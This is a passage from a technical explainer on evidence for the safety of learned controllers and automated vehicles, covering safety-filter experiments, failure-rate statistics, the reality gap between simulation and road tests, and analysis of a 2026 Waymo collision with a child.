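| Average speed in m/s, true value | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |

At a coefficient of 0.4, the filter trained for a dry road failed every time, which agrees with the stopping-distance calculation for the wet road. The failures on the right of the table are more surprising, because there the car had more grip than the filter assumed. Assuming weak brakes is inefficient but safe for a car that only brakes, but a pessimistic assumption can be dangerous when the car also steers. Sahin and colleagues attribute these failures to the filter's conservative commands. One plausible explanation is that a steering correction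 sized for slippery tyres turns a car with good tyres too far.

In a test of how large the error can be, the true and assumed friction coefficients ranged independently from 0.52 to 1.32, with 30 runs for each of the 81 combinations. The car stayed on the road when the assumed value was within about 0.1 of the true one. For a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.2 caused failures in 40% of runs if the assumed value was too low and 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.3 caused failures in about 90%. On a more slippery surface, overestimating the coefficient caused more failures than underestimating it. With a true value of 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to failures in 73% of runs, while assuming 0.52 led to failures in 17%.

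An engineer can allow for some of this uncertainty. When Sahin and colleagues made the filter use the worst safety value for any grip within 10% of the estimate, the car had no failures at any grip level in the table and drove 0.5% to 8% slower on the unfamiliar tracks. The simulation cannot show whether a real car would know its grip to within 10% when it reaches a patch of ice.

### Model cars and a small drone

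In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) put a predictive filter on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled racing car. The track was 80 centimetres wide, and cameras around the room measured the car's position. The filter planned 60 steps ahead at 80 steps a second, a horizon of three quarters of a second. A constraint kept the car's front corners between the track edges.

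A person first drove the car with a joystick. The filter passed the driver's commands almost unchanged until the driver deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter then changed the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

The second driver was a neural network that learned by imitating a planning program that was slower but drove better. In each round of training, the network drove the real car, the planning program calculated the actions it would have taken in the states the car had visited, and the network trained again on the enlarged set of examples. At first the network steered to cut corners on the track, and the filter had to intervene repeatedly. After a few rounds the network drove more consistently and needed almost no major corrections. The filter let the network collect data on the real track while it still drove poorly,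 without a person standing by to intervene.

These runs support the method more than the theorem. The filter's model included no disturbance or model error, and Tearle and colleagues used soft constraints for the track edges so that the planning problem always had a solution. Their terminal set is invariant on a stretch of constant curvature, but not strictly where one curve meets another. They searched from 1,000 random starting points for a state from which the car would leave the set, and found none. This is good evidence, but such a search can miss an exception. They show individual laps and do not compare them with unfiltered laps, so the experiment does not give a violation rate with or without the filter.

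Carron, Bodmer and colleagues (2022), in *Chronos and CRS*, built a successor to this car on the same commercial chassis for less than 300 dollars, together with software that can drive either the real car or a simulated one. To compare the simulator with reality, they tested three controllers, each with two ways of estimating the car's speed, and started the simulated and real cars from the same conditions. The plotted paths look similar over several laps, but Carron and colleagues judged this by eye and did not measure the distance between the paths.

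None of these runs used the safety filter that comes with the software. A filter is a harder test for a simulator than ordinary driving, because a filter that interferes as little as possible lets the car approach the edge of the track, where a prediction error that would be harmless in the middle can cause a violation. Replacing a simple speed estimator with one that uses a model of the car also reduced the fastest controller's average lap time from 7.23 to 6.92 seconds, because the estimates arrived with less delay. The filter's proof does not account for such delays.

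AL-Sunni and colleagues then tested their bank of models on a real drone weighing a few dozen grams. For comparison, they flew the same filter with a single fixed model. A fan pushed the drone towards an obstacle as it flew past the obstacle to a goal. The drone crossed the safety limit in none of the eight flights with the bank of models and in six of the eight with the fixed model.

They then hung a swinging weight from the drone. With the bank of models, the drone hovered safely next to the obstacle and stayed safe when they cut the rope in flight. The cut is a demanding test because it changes the force on the drone instantly, and many adaptive methods need time to revise their estimates. This filter chose a model using only the last three steps, or 0.06 seconds, so it soon stopped using data from before the cut. The cut could not be compared with the fixed-model filter, which had already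 violated the limit with the weight attached.

A separate test on a miniature racing car used a different bank, with 10,000 models of varying tyre stiffness and friction, in a predictive controller with a barrier constraint. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model it crashed on both, even though that model was based on rubber tyres. A model can therefore be wrong even when the equipment has not changed, for example because the car now drives harder than it did when the engineers recorded their data.

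In all the hardware tests, the filter used only the best-fitting model. The theorem applies only if the filter retains at least one model that is no more optimistic than the truth, and the best-fitting model may not be. The filter worked in these flights, but a larger set of models would have been closer to what the theorem requires.

### A driver who tries to leave the road

Two groups of experiments in 2026 used full-size cars at the limits of their tyres' grip. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a driver tried to race around an oval track six metres wide, with 20-metre straights and turns of 12-metre radius. A learned filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians and reduced the torque by more than 1,200 newton metres as the car entered the turns.

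The car slowed from 13.5 metres per second on the straights to 9.7 at the turns. Taking a turn with a 12-metre radius at the higher speed would require a sideways acceleration of 15 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary tyres can provide, while the lower speed requires about 8. The filter therefore had to act before the turn, while the car was still well inside the road.

The car stayed on the road throughout the experiment. To estimate what the filter had prevented, Dallas and colleagues applied the driver's steering from one turn to a simulated car, which left the road. Simulation is a sensible substitute for letting a real car leave the road, but the result depends on the vehicle model they also used to train the filter.

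In a more adversarial test, Sahin and colleagues had a professional driver try to leave a corridor 6.8 metres wide. The car reached 20.8 metres per second and accelerations close to 1 g on a dry test surface, but its centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. The safety filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. It intervened in 15% of samples deep inside the safe set and 99% near the edge, where it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

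The high intervention rate mostly reflects the driver's instructions, and an ordinary driver would presumably trigger the filter less often. The definition of safety was also lenient, because only the centre of gravity had to stay in the corridor. A car 1.8 metres wide could put almost half its width over the line without a violation. On a road with a kerb or oncoming traffic, the constraint would have to cover the whole car. Tearle and colleagues attempted this by constraining the front corners of their car.

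Sahin and colleagues also repeated the test with the filter's friction coefficient set to 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00. They estimated the true value at 0.92. The car stayed in the corridor each time. In simulation, the first failures had appeared at 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the car. The hardware tests therefore confirmed that small errors are harmless, but not that the simulator correctly predicts where the filter begins to fail. A run at 0.72 or 1.12 would have been more informative than another run at 0.92.

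The intervention rate varied a lot between drives. Two consecutive drives at a setting of 0.85 differed by 23 percentage points, while changing the setting from 0.92 to 0.80 shifted the rate by only 4 points. If drives at the same setting typically differ by 23 points, it would take hundreds of drives to measure a 4-point effect.

An autonomous controller then drove ten laps with each of three versions of the filter. On the oval, laps averaged 18.43 seconds with a filter trained on the test site's own tracks, 18.08 with one trained only on other tracks, and 17.85 with one given extra training on data from the site. The filter thus handled an unfamiliar track without noticeably slowing the car. There are no lap times without a filter, so how much the filter itself slows the car is unknown. Measuring this would have required a second controller that was fast and safe by itself, because the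 one used was too aggressive to stay in the corridor alone.

Sahin and colleagues report how often the car stayed in the corridor, but as with the drone, the experiment did not test a proven guarantee. A neural network only approximates the safe set, and they explicitly treat theirs as uncertified, leaving formal verification to other methods.

### How much a clean record proves

A few runs can be enough to compare two filters. When the drone flew past the obstacle, the filter with the fixed model failed in six of eight flights, and the filter with the bank of models failed in none. If the two were equally reliable, the chance that all six failures would occur with the fixed model would be about 1 in 290.

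The same eight flights are much weaker evidence that the better filter is safe. A filter that fails in 31% of flights would still complete eight in a row about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, if the runs are independent and similar to those in which the filter will be used. The exact values are:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with them (95% confidence) | Chance that a filter with a 2% failure rate passes |
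|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 26 | 11% | 59% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero |

A few dozen safe runs can therefore rule out that a filter fails in a quarter of cases, but they can't distinguish a success rate of 98% from one of 92%, let alone support a claim of 99.9%. One failure is consistent with a 98% success rate, but it raises the number of runs needed to support that claim from 149 to 236.

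Dallas and colleagues trained many networks in simulation to compare ways of choosing training data for learned filters. With a small network and little training, their method reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30%, and with longer training the rate fell to about 8%. The network on the real car may have been better. But a filter with a failure rate of 8% has about an even chance of completing eight runs without a failure, so a short demonstration could easily miss the problem.

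At 18 seconds a lap, collecting 2,995 runs would take only about 15 hours. Making the runs count as separate evidence is harder, because laps by one car on one dry afternoon share the same tyres, surface and sensor calibration. If the brakes are weaker than modelled, they are weaker on every lap. A thousand laps can show that a filter works reliably under those conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about how it performs in rain.

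Wabersich and colleagues guarantee 98% at each time step, but steps within an episode depend on each other, so counting the 1,800 steps in 30 clean episodes as 1,800 tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Part of their probability also expresses uncertainty about the car's constants. They describe a single 30-second recording, and repeating the learning with a model from that recording tests only one estimate of the constants. To check a 99% claim about the estimates, someone would have to record new data, fit a new model and calculate new limits for at least 299 cars with different constants, and every car's true constants would have to lie inside the calculated region. This is easy in a simulator but very expensive with real cars.

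A test with one controller also covers only the states that this controller visits. The theorems apply to any proposal, but the experiments used a linear rule, a handful of neural networks and a few human drivers. Retraining a network can send the car into situations that no earlier test included. A professional driver who tries to defeat the filter is a better test of the claim that the car stays safe under any proposal, because the driver looks for a weakness on every run. These runs cannot give a failure rate, because the driver does not choose manoeuvres at random, and the driver may also overlook a manoeuvre that a computer search would find.

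Engineers can learn more from each run by recording how close it came to a failure. In simulations by AL-Sunni and colleagues, three settings of their filter succeeded from nearly every start, so success rate could not distinguish them. But the typical closest distance to an obstacle was 16.7 centimetres when the filter used only the best-fitting model, and 26.7 centimetres when it had to satisfy the largest set of plausible models.

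Measuring the assumptions directly also helps. Sahin and colleagues compared the accelerations the full-size car reached with those its model predicted. The car accelerated harder than predicted near the handling limit and less hard than predicted over much of the rest of its range. The largest gap in any direction was 3.2 metres per second squared, about a third of the acceleration the assumed grip allows. The car never left the corridor, so counting violations would not have revealed the error.

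## Simulation as evidence for automated vehicles

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It must detect other road users, predict what they will do, plan a path and follow it. Far more can go wrong than in a test of one filtered controller on an empty track. The worst failures are also rare, so a few hundred test drives reveal little about them.

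### How many miles a road test needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. One benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States at the time. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes their method as a binomial model, in which each mile either ends in a failure or doesn't.

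If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The 3/n rule from the previous section applies here, with miles in place of runs. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes the RAND report's example that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the required miles.

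A safe vehicle can easily fail this test. One with half the benchmark rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of it would have a 74% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. If a vehicle's true rate is 20% below the benchmark, it would have to drive about 6 billion miles, with about 54 deaths, to have a 50% chance of showing that it is better than the benchmark.

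Engineers also keep changing the software. If they release a new version every month and the count restarts each time, the fleet of 100 cars drives only 1.8 million miles with each version. With no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 150 times the benchmark. Starting from zero after every update is probably too strict, since most of the code stays the same, but counting earlier miles requires an argument that the change did not affect safety.

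Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before vehicles go on sale. Simulation is the obvious alternative. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it makes dangerous situations repeatable, costs less and can run on many computers at once. It also doesn't expose anyone to the failures the test is meant to find.

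### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Simulating ordinary traffic is still slow. A thousand simulated cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 15 months to cover 275 million miles, and almost all of that driving would be uneventful. *Rare-event sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, then corrects for the difference.

In the lane example from the earlier sections, gusts push the car sideways by a Gaussian distance with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Suppose the car leaves its lane only when a single gust pushes it more than 22.5 centimetres to the right, which happens in about one gust in 294,000. Ordinary simulation needs about 29 million gusts to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

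*Importance sampling*, the standard form of rare-event sampling, draws the gusts from a different distribution, for example one with the same spread but centred on 22.5 centimetres. Half the simulated gusts now push the car out of its lane. Each failure counts only in proportion to a weight:

weight = (probability density of the gust on the road)/(probability density of the gust in the simulator)

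A gust of 22.5 centimetres counts as about 1/25,000 of a failure, and a gust of 27.5 centimetres as less than one two-millionth. Dividing the sum of these weights by the number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. About 510 gusts now give the same accuracy as 29 million did before.

The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. If equally strong gusts to the left also push the car out of its lane, the estimate is only half the true probability. The 510 runs would not reveal this, because almost none of them contains a strong gust to the left. The weights must also be based on accurate frequencies. If the real standard deviation is 5.5 centimetres instead of 5, the true probability is about six times the estimate.

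Engineers rarely know in advance which conditions will make a complete ADS fail, so they have to search for them. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of *corner cases*, the unusual and high-risk situations that an ADS may handle badly. Of these studies, 87 looked for or generated such cases. Methods for finding corner cases usually combine a search algorithm with a simulator.

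Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a worked example of such a search. Their car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, stopped partway and then walked on. They varied three numbers:

- the delay before the pedestrian set off, from 7 to 15 seconds;
- the distance the pedestrian walked before hesitating, from 4 to 7 metres;
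- the length of the hesitation, from 1 to 3 seconds.

A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead would be at most 40 centimetres from the bumper. A program simulated 1,294 randomly drawn combinations, and 2% of the runs, or about 26, were unsafe. The unsafe combinations followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed.

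This 2% is the share of unsafe runs when every value in the three ranges is equally likely and the pedestrian hesitates every time. To turn it into an accident rate on the road, engineers would need to know how often pedestrians behave in each of these ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues also distinguish showing that a test campaign can find failures from estimating the risk in service.

### What more runs cannot fix

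More simulation runs reduce the *sampling error* that comes from trying only some of the cases in the simulator, but not the error of the simulator itself.

Suppose a simulator leaves out a situation that a vehicle meets once in 100,000 miles, such as a mattress falling off the car ahead, and that the vehicle crashes in 1% of these encounters. The omission hides

(1/100,000) × (1/100) = 1/10,000,000

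crashes per mile, or 10 per 100 million miles. After 275 million simulated miles without a crash, an engineer could claim with 95% confidence that the crash rate in the simulator is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. After 27.5 billion miles, the limit would fall to about 0.01. The true rate would still be at least 10, and nothing in the simulated results would show it. On real roads, the same 275 million miles would have produced about 27 crashes from this one situation.

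The difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one is the *reality gap*. A missing situation is only one cause. The simulated cameras, brakes, pedestrians or computer delays can also differ from the real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the gap can mislead engineers:

- *False confidence* arises when the simulator is kinder than reality, so the vehicle passes tests that it would fail on a road.
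- *False alarms* are simulated failures that do not occur in reality. Engineers then spend time on faults in the simulator instead of faults in the vehicle.

False confidence is usually worse than a false alarm, because the vehicle may go into service with an undiscovered fault. Engineers can reduce false confidence by requiring a larger margin in simulation, but this produces more false alarms. To choose the margin sensibly, they need to know how often each kind of error occurs, which requires real tests.

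### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont and colleagues chose their scenario with such a comparison in mind. Their simulator contained a detailed copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The copy was built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. From the 1,294 simulated runs, they picked seven cases and repeated them at the real site with a Lincoln MKZ and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. The same open-source driving software, Apollo 3.5, drove both the simulated and the real car.

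Two of the seven cases had been unsafe in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were robustly safe, with only safe cases around them. The real car made 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 10 | 1 |
| Robustly safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit the dummy.

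Simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests. If its results had been unrelated to the track results, the chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among the eight predicted failures would be below 1%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although several used the same settings. The evidence that simulation can identify safe cases is much weaker, because five safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

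Simulation and track tests differed far more in the distances they recorded than in whether they classed a run as safe. In one marginal case, the simulated car and pedestrian came no closer than 5.85 metres, measured between their centres. On the track, the first run of that case came within 1.94 metres, a very near miss and the only unsafe run outside the predicted failures. The other two runs reached 5.73 and 6.36 metres. In one robustly safe case, the simulated minimum was 5.45 metres, but one track run came within 2.79 metres, 29 centimetres above the limit.

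In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated one. An engineer who looked only at the average error would have concluded that the simulator was conservative, and would have missed the one run with the important error, in which the real car came closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one.

### Why the runs differed

Some of the differences came from the experiment rather than the simulator. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so a person started it when a timer ran out. GPS errors also shifted the car's starting position. To remove part of this effect, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with good position records, measured when and how the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five times with those values.

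They compared the resulting paths with the *Skorokhod metric*, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in both position and timing. A gap of 1 metre at one point gives a distance of 1, and so does a constant delay of 1 second. The real and simulated paths were between 5.05 and 10.88 apart, while the five simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1.11 to 3.67 on average. For example, the simulated car turned visibly more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

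Engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road if the simulated and real paths were close enough. If the real path can deviate from the simulated one by at most 5 metres, the car must stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian in simulation to be sure of staying at least 2.5 metres away in reality. None of the seven cases chosen for the track reached 7.5 metres; their simulated distances ranged from 1.91 to 5.95 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

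Identical simulations varied even though the simulator was deterministic, so the differences must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A simulated pass may therefore depend on chance, and an engineer who runs each case only once cannot tell whether it does.

The track tests also showed what went wrong in the unsafe runs, which a pass or fail result would have hidden. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four unsafe runs, it alternated between giving way and going first. A simulator can reproduce planning faults like these even with poor images, whereas a missed detection depends on what the sensors record.

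Real tests like these are slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for around 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a quicker check for false alarms that uses existing recordings. An engineer describes the simulated failure in a short program, for example "a car 4 to 10 metres ahead, outside an intersection". An algorithm translates the program into mathematical conditions and searches a labelled collection of real sensor data for scenes that satisfy them. The engineer then runs the ADS's detection software on those scenes to see whether it fails there too.

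The method can show that a detection failure was an artefact of artificial images. However, it examines single moments, so it cannot test whether the car brakes in time. Recorded images also don't change with the car's actions, so if the software brakes harder than the recording vehicle did, the next image still shows the scene from that vehicle's position. The search returns nothing if no one has recorded the situation, which is likely for the rarest failures.

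### When simulators disagree

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system and also differed from reality. If an engineer has no real test and compares two simulators instead, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

Some researchers make use of these disagreements. The *digital siblings* approach combines predictions from several simulators, and *MultiSim* searches for failures across simulators. A failure that appears in several simulators is less likely to be a quirk of one program. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests.

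A second simulator helps more if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose each of two simulators misses 20% of the failures that would occur on a road. If the misses are independent, both simulators miss only 4% of the failures. If the simulators share a tyre model that causes all the misses, they miss the same 20%, so the second simulator makes the engineer more confident without catching any more failures. Developers of simulators often borrow the same published models and data, so they would have to demonstrate independence.

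### What researchers measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed the research on the reality gap in ADS testing. They searched a database of scientific publications in May 2026, found 4,195 results, and selected 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap, and 76 of those also measure it. The other 56 only measure it. Nearly all 235 studies report some form of evaluation, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones.

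They sorted the measurements into four families, which follow an error through the vehicle:

| Family | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | Share of pedestrians detected | 107 |
| Behaviour of the ADS | Speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collisions or near misses | 34 |

Only 61 studies, about a quarter, use measurements from at least two families. Nine use at least three, and three use all four.

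This matters because a difference in one family may or may not affect the next. More realistic images may leave the car's driving unchanged, so a study that measures only image quality cannot show that simulated tests have become more reliable. Conversely, a tiny timing error can change the outcome of a test. In the earlier braking example, a delay of 0.12 seconds turned a safe stop into a collision, and comparing camera images would not reveal the delay.

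The count probably overstates how many studies trace an error to a changed test result, because a study can measure both image quality and collisions without examining whether one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies make this connection. But they searched only peer-reviewed papers in English, so they may have missed detailed comparisons that companies have not published. Four-fifths of the studies released no code or data, which makes it hard for others to check a claim that a simulator matches reality.

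One recommendation is to run paired tests, in which the same automated driving system drives the same scenario in simulation and in reality. The results should count false confidence, where the system passes only in simulation, separately from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. Tests near the limit between pass and fail should also be reported separately from routine ones. If 95 of 100 tests are easy, two simulators can both agree with reality 95% of the time even if one of them is wrong in every difficult case.

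### What a human driver would have done

Simulation can also be used to compare an ADS with a hypothetical human driver. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had used simulation to support the claim that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. In 2026, Waymo used such a comparison to defend its vehicle after a collision with a child.

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in Santa Monica, California. The collision happened in a school zone, between intersections, according to the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the child suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from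 about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the child stood up and walked to the pavement, and Waymo later reported minor injuries.

In Waymo's computer model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School, Prompting Federal Safety* (2026) quotes the company calling the reduction in speed a demonstration of its system's "material safety benefit".

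If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes about 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2 metres. The difference is 2 metres, which a car at 17 miles per hour covers in about a quarter of a second. Waymo is therefore claiming, in effect, that its car began to brake about a quarter of a second earlier than an attentive person would have.

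That is plausible, since a computer can react faster than a person. But the figure of 14 miles per hour is sensitive to the assumed reaction time. If the human in the model reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would be about 12 miles per hour, and a tenth of a second later, about 16. Real drivers' reaction times differ by much more than a tenth of a second, so the model is not precise enough to justify giving a single speed without a range for one event.

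Comparing the car with a fully attentive driver sets a high standard, because many human drivers are tired or looking at a phone. The assumption about speed favours Waymo, however, because the simulated human approaches at the same 17 miles per hour, whereas a careful human might have slowed down before the child appeared. In opening its investigation, NHTSA (2026), the US regulator for vehicle safety, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Santa Monica Next reports that the regulator will examine whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

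The same braking calculation suggests that driving 1 to 3 miles per hour slower could have mattered as much as reacting faster, but the comparison leaves this out by giving both drivers the same speed. If the human needs one second to react, the figures above imply that the child appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. Within that distance, the human could have stopped completely from about 14 miles per hour, and Waymo's car from about 16. Other plausible reaction times barely change these speeds. The calculation is crude because it uses rounded speeds and treats the child as standing at a fixed point.

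Public reactions split along similar lines. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* describes critics who saw a dangerous experiment on public streets and defenders who saw proof that the technology is safer than a human. Waymo's model covers only the last second or two before the impact, while the critics mostly question whether the car should have been driving like that near a school.

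Nobody can test this counterfactual directly, because the event will not happen again with a human at the wheel. Engineers can check parts of the model, for example by comparing its reaction times with those of real drivers in similar emergencies. One collision chosen because it made the news cannot show how the two drivers compare overall, so to support a general claim, a company would also have to apply the model to every serious encounter, including those in which a human would have done better.

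### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

Engineers can use an imperfect simulator without trusting it completely. *Sim2Val*, one of the methods that Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss, uses paired measurements and a statistical technique called *control variates*. The engineer runs a small number of scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and a much larger number in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is

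real average in the pairs − β × (simulated average in the pairs − simulated average in all scenarios)

The number β measures how strongly real results vary with simulated ones.

Suppose a car stops in an average of 19.6 metres over 20 track tests. The simulator gives an average of 18.9 metres for the same 20 tests and 18.4 metres for 10,000 simulated tests, so the track tests were slightly harder than usual. With β = 1, the estimate is 19.6 − (18.9 − 18.4) = 19.1 metres. The simulated distances are 0.7 metres too short on average in the paired tests, but a constant error cancels out, so the simulated distances only have to be longer in the harder tests.

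The method's benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results. With many simulated tests and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. At a correlation of 0.9, the 20 real tests are as informative as 105 would be without the simulator. At 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 27, so a poor simulator saves little work, though it also does little harm.

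The scenarios for the real tests must be a random sample of those in the simulator, or the engineer must correct for how they were chosen. The results of Fremont and colleagues show why. In simulation, 2% of the cases were unsafe. On the track, 5 of 8 runs of such cases were unsafe, and so was 1 of 15 runs of the others. Combining these gives an estimated failure rate on the track of

2% × 5/8 + 98% × 1/15 ≈ 7.8%

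This estimate is almost four times the simulated rate, and most of it comes from a single run. It is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 runs came from marginal cases that Fremont and colleagues had picked for being close to failures. With only the robustly safe runs, none of which failed, the estimate would be about 1.3%.

The true failure rate depends almost entirely on how often the car fails in cases that are safe in simulation, because these make up 98% of the total. Engineers who want to estimate that rate should therefore spend nearly all their real tests on these cases. Those tests would be poorly suited to finding faults, for which engineers should instead test the predicted failures, because these produced five of the six unsafe runs on the track.

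Lambertenghi and colleagues also suggest conformal prediction, which ranks past errors to bound the next one. In the 23 track runs, the real distance fell short of the simulated one by at most 3.91 metres. If the next run arises in the same way as these, there is at most a 1 in 24 chance that its shortfall is larger. To have about 96% confidence of keeping 2.5 metres on the track, a case would therefore need a simulated distance of at least 6.41 metres. Even the robustly safe cases fall short, at 5.45 and 5.95 metres. The 23 runs repeated only seven hand-picked cases, so they don't really meet the condition that the next run arises in the same way, but the calculation shows how a modest number of real runs can set a margin for the simulated ones.

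A single test can also combine the two. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car drives on an empty track while a computer supplies virtual traffic and pedestrians. The brakes, tyres and delays are real, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. However, the virtual pedestrian reaches the driving software through artificial sensor data, so the test provides little evidence of whether the cameras would have detected a real child. Of the 179 studies aimed at reducing the reality gap, 56 mix real equipment with simulation in this or a similar way.

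Retraining the ADS, replacing a camera or updating the simulator can also change which differences between the simulator and reality matter, so earlier paired results may no longer hold. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which comparisons a change affects and repeating only those. This could avoid restarting the count after every update, but they note that researchers still need to test how many important disagreements it would miss.

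None of these methods can correct for a situation that the simulator leaves out, because the paired tests come from the simulator's list of scenarios. In the earlier example, the missing situation occurs once in 100,000 miles, so a fleet would encounter it about ten times in a million miles of ordinary driving. A million miles is far too few to measure a fatality rate, but it is enough for engineers to notice the situation and add it to the simulator.

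## Evidence from vehicles in service and what regulators require

Proofs and simulations cover the hazards that someone thought to include, but vehicles in service also encounter hazards that no one included. Waymo has had to change its software or restrict its driving because of gates and chains across roadways, flooded lanes, freeway construction zones and stopped school buses. These are all ordinary hazards that a developer could have simulated.

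A hazard shows up in a service record only after people have been exposed to it. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to measure a rate, engineers have usually replaced the software that drove most of the miles.

### A backup controller that has flown for years

The F-16's Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system described at the start, is probably the best-known safety filter with a long service record. It applies the test for a fixed backup controller, with a terrain map as the constraint. The US Air Force has flown the system since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

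Prevented crashes into the ground are easier to identify than prevented crashes on a road. Investigators who know the aircraft's height, speed and descent can calculate whether it would have hit the ground, because the ground does not move. It is harder to establish that two cars would have collided, because the other driver might have swerved.

The number of saves doesn't show how often the system takes over unnecessarily. Suppose an aircraft needs saving once in 100,000 flight hours and the system activates wrongly once in 1,000 hours. Pilots then experience 100 unwanted activations for every save, and some pilots will turn the system off. This is one reason the system's developers put avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions.

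The record is also weak evidence about learned controllers, because Auto GCAS guards trained pilots, who rarely fly towards the ground, so it seldom has to act. The filter on the full-size car in the earlier experiments changed a hostile driver's commands 84% of the time, and a controller early in its training could need almost as much correction. A dozen recoveries without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 22%. Even if the recovery failed once in 1,000 activations, a controller that triggered it ten times a day would crash after about three months on average.

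### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), which opened the regulator's first school-bus inquiry. At that pace, the total would have reached about 230 million by November 2026.

Waymo compares this record with estimates for human drivers. In late 2025 it claimed 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A spokesperson quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* said its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians was a twelfth of the human rate. By November 2026, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on the news aggregator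 HeadTopics.

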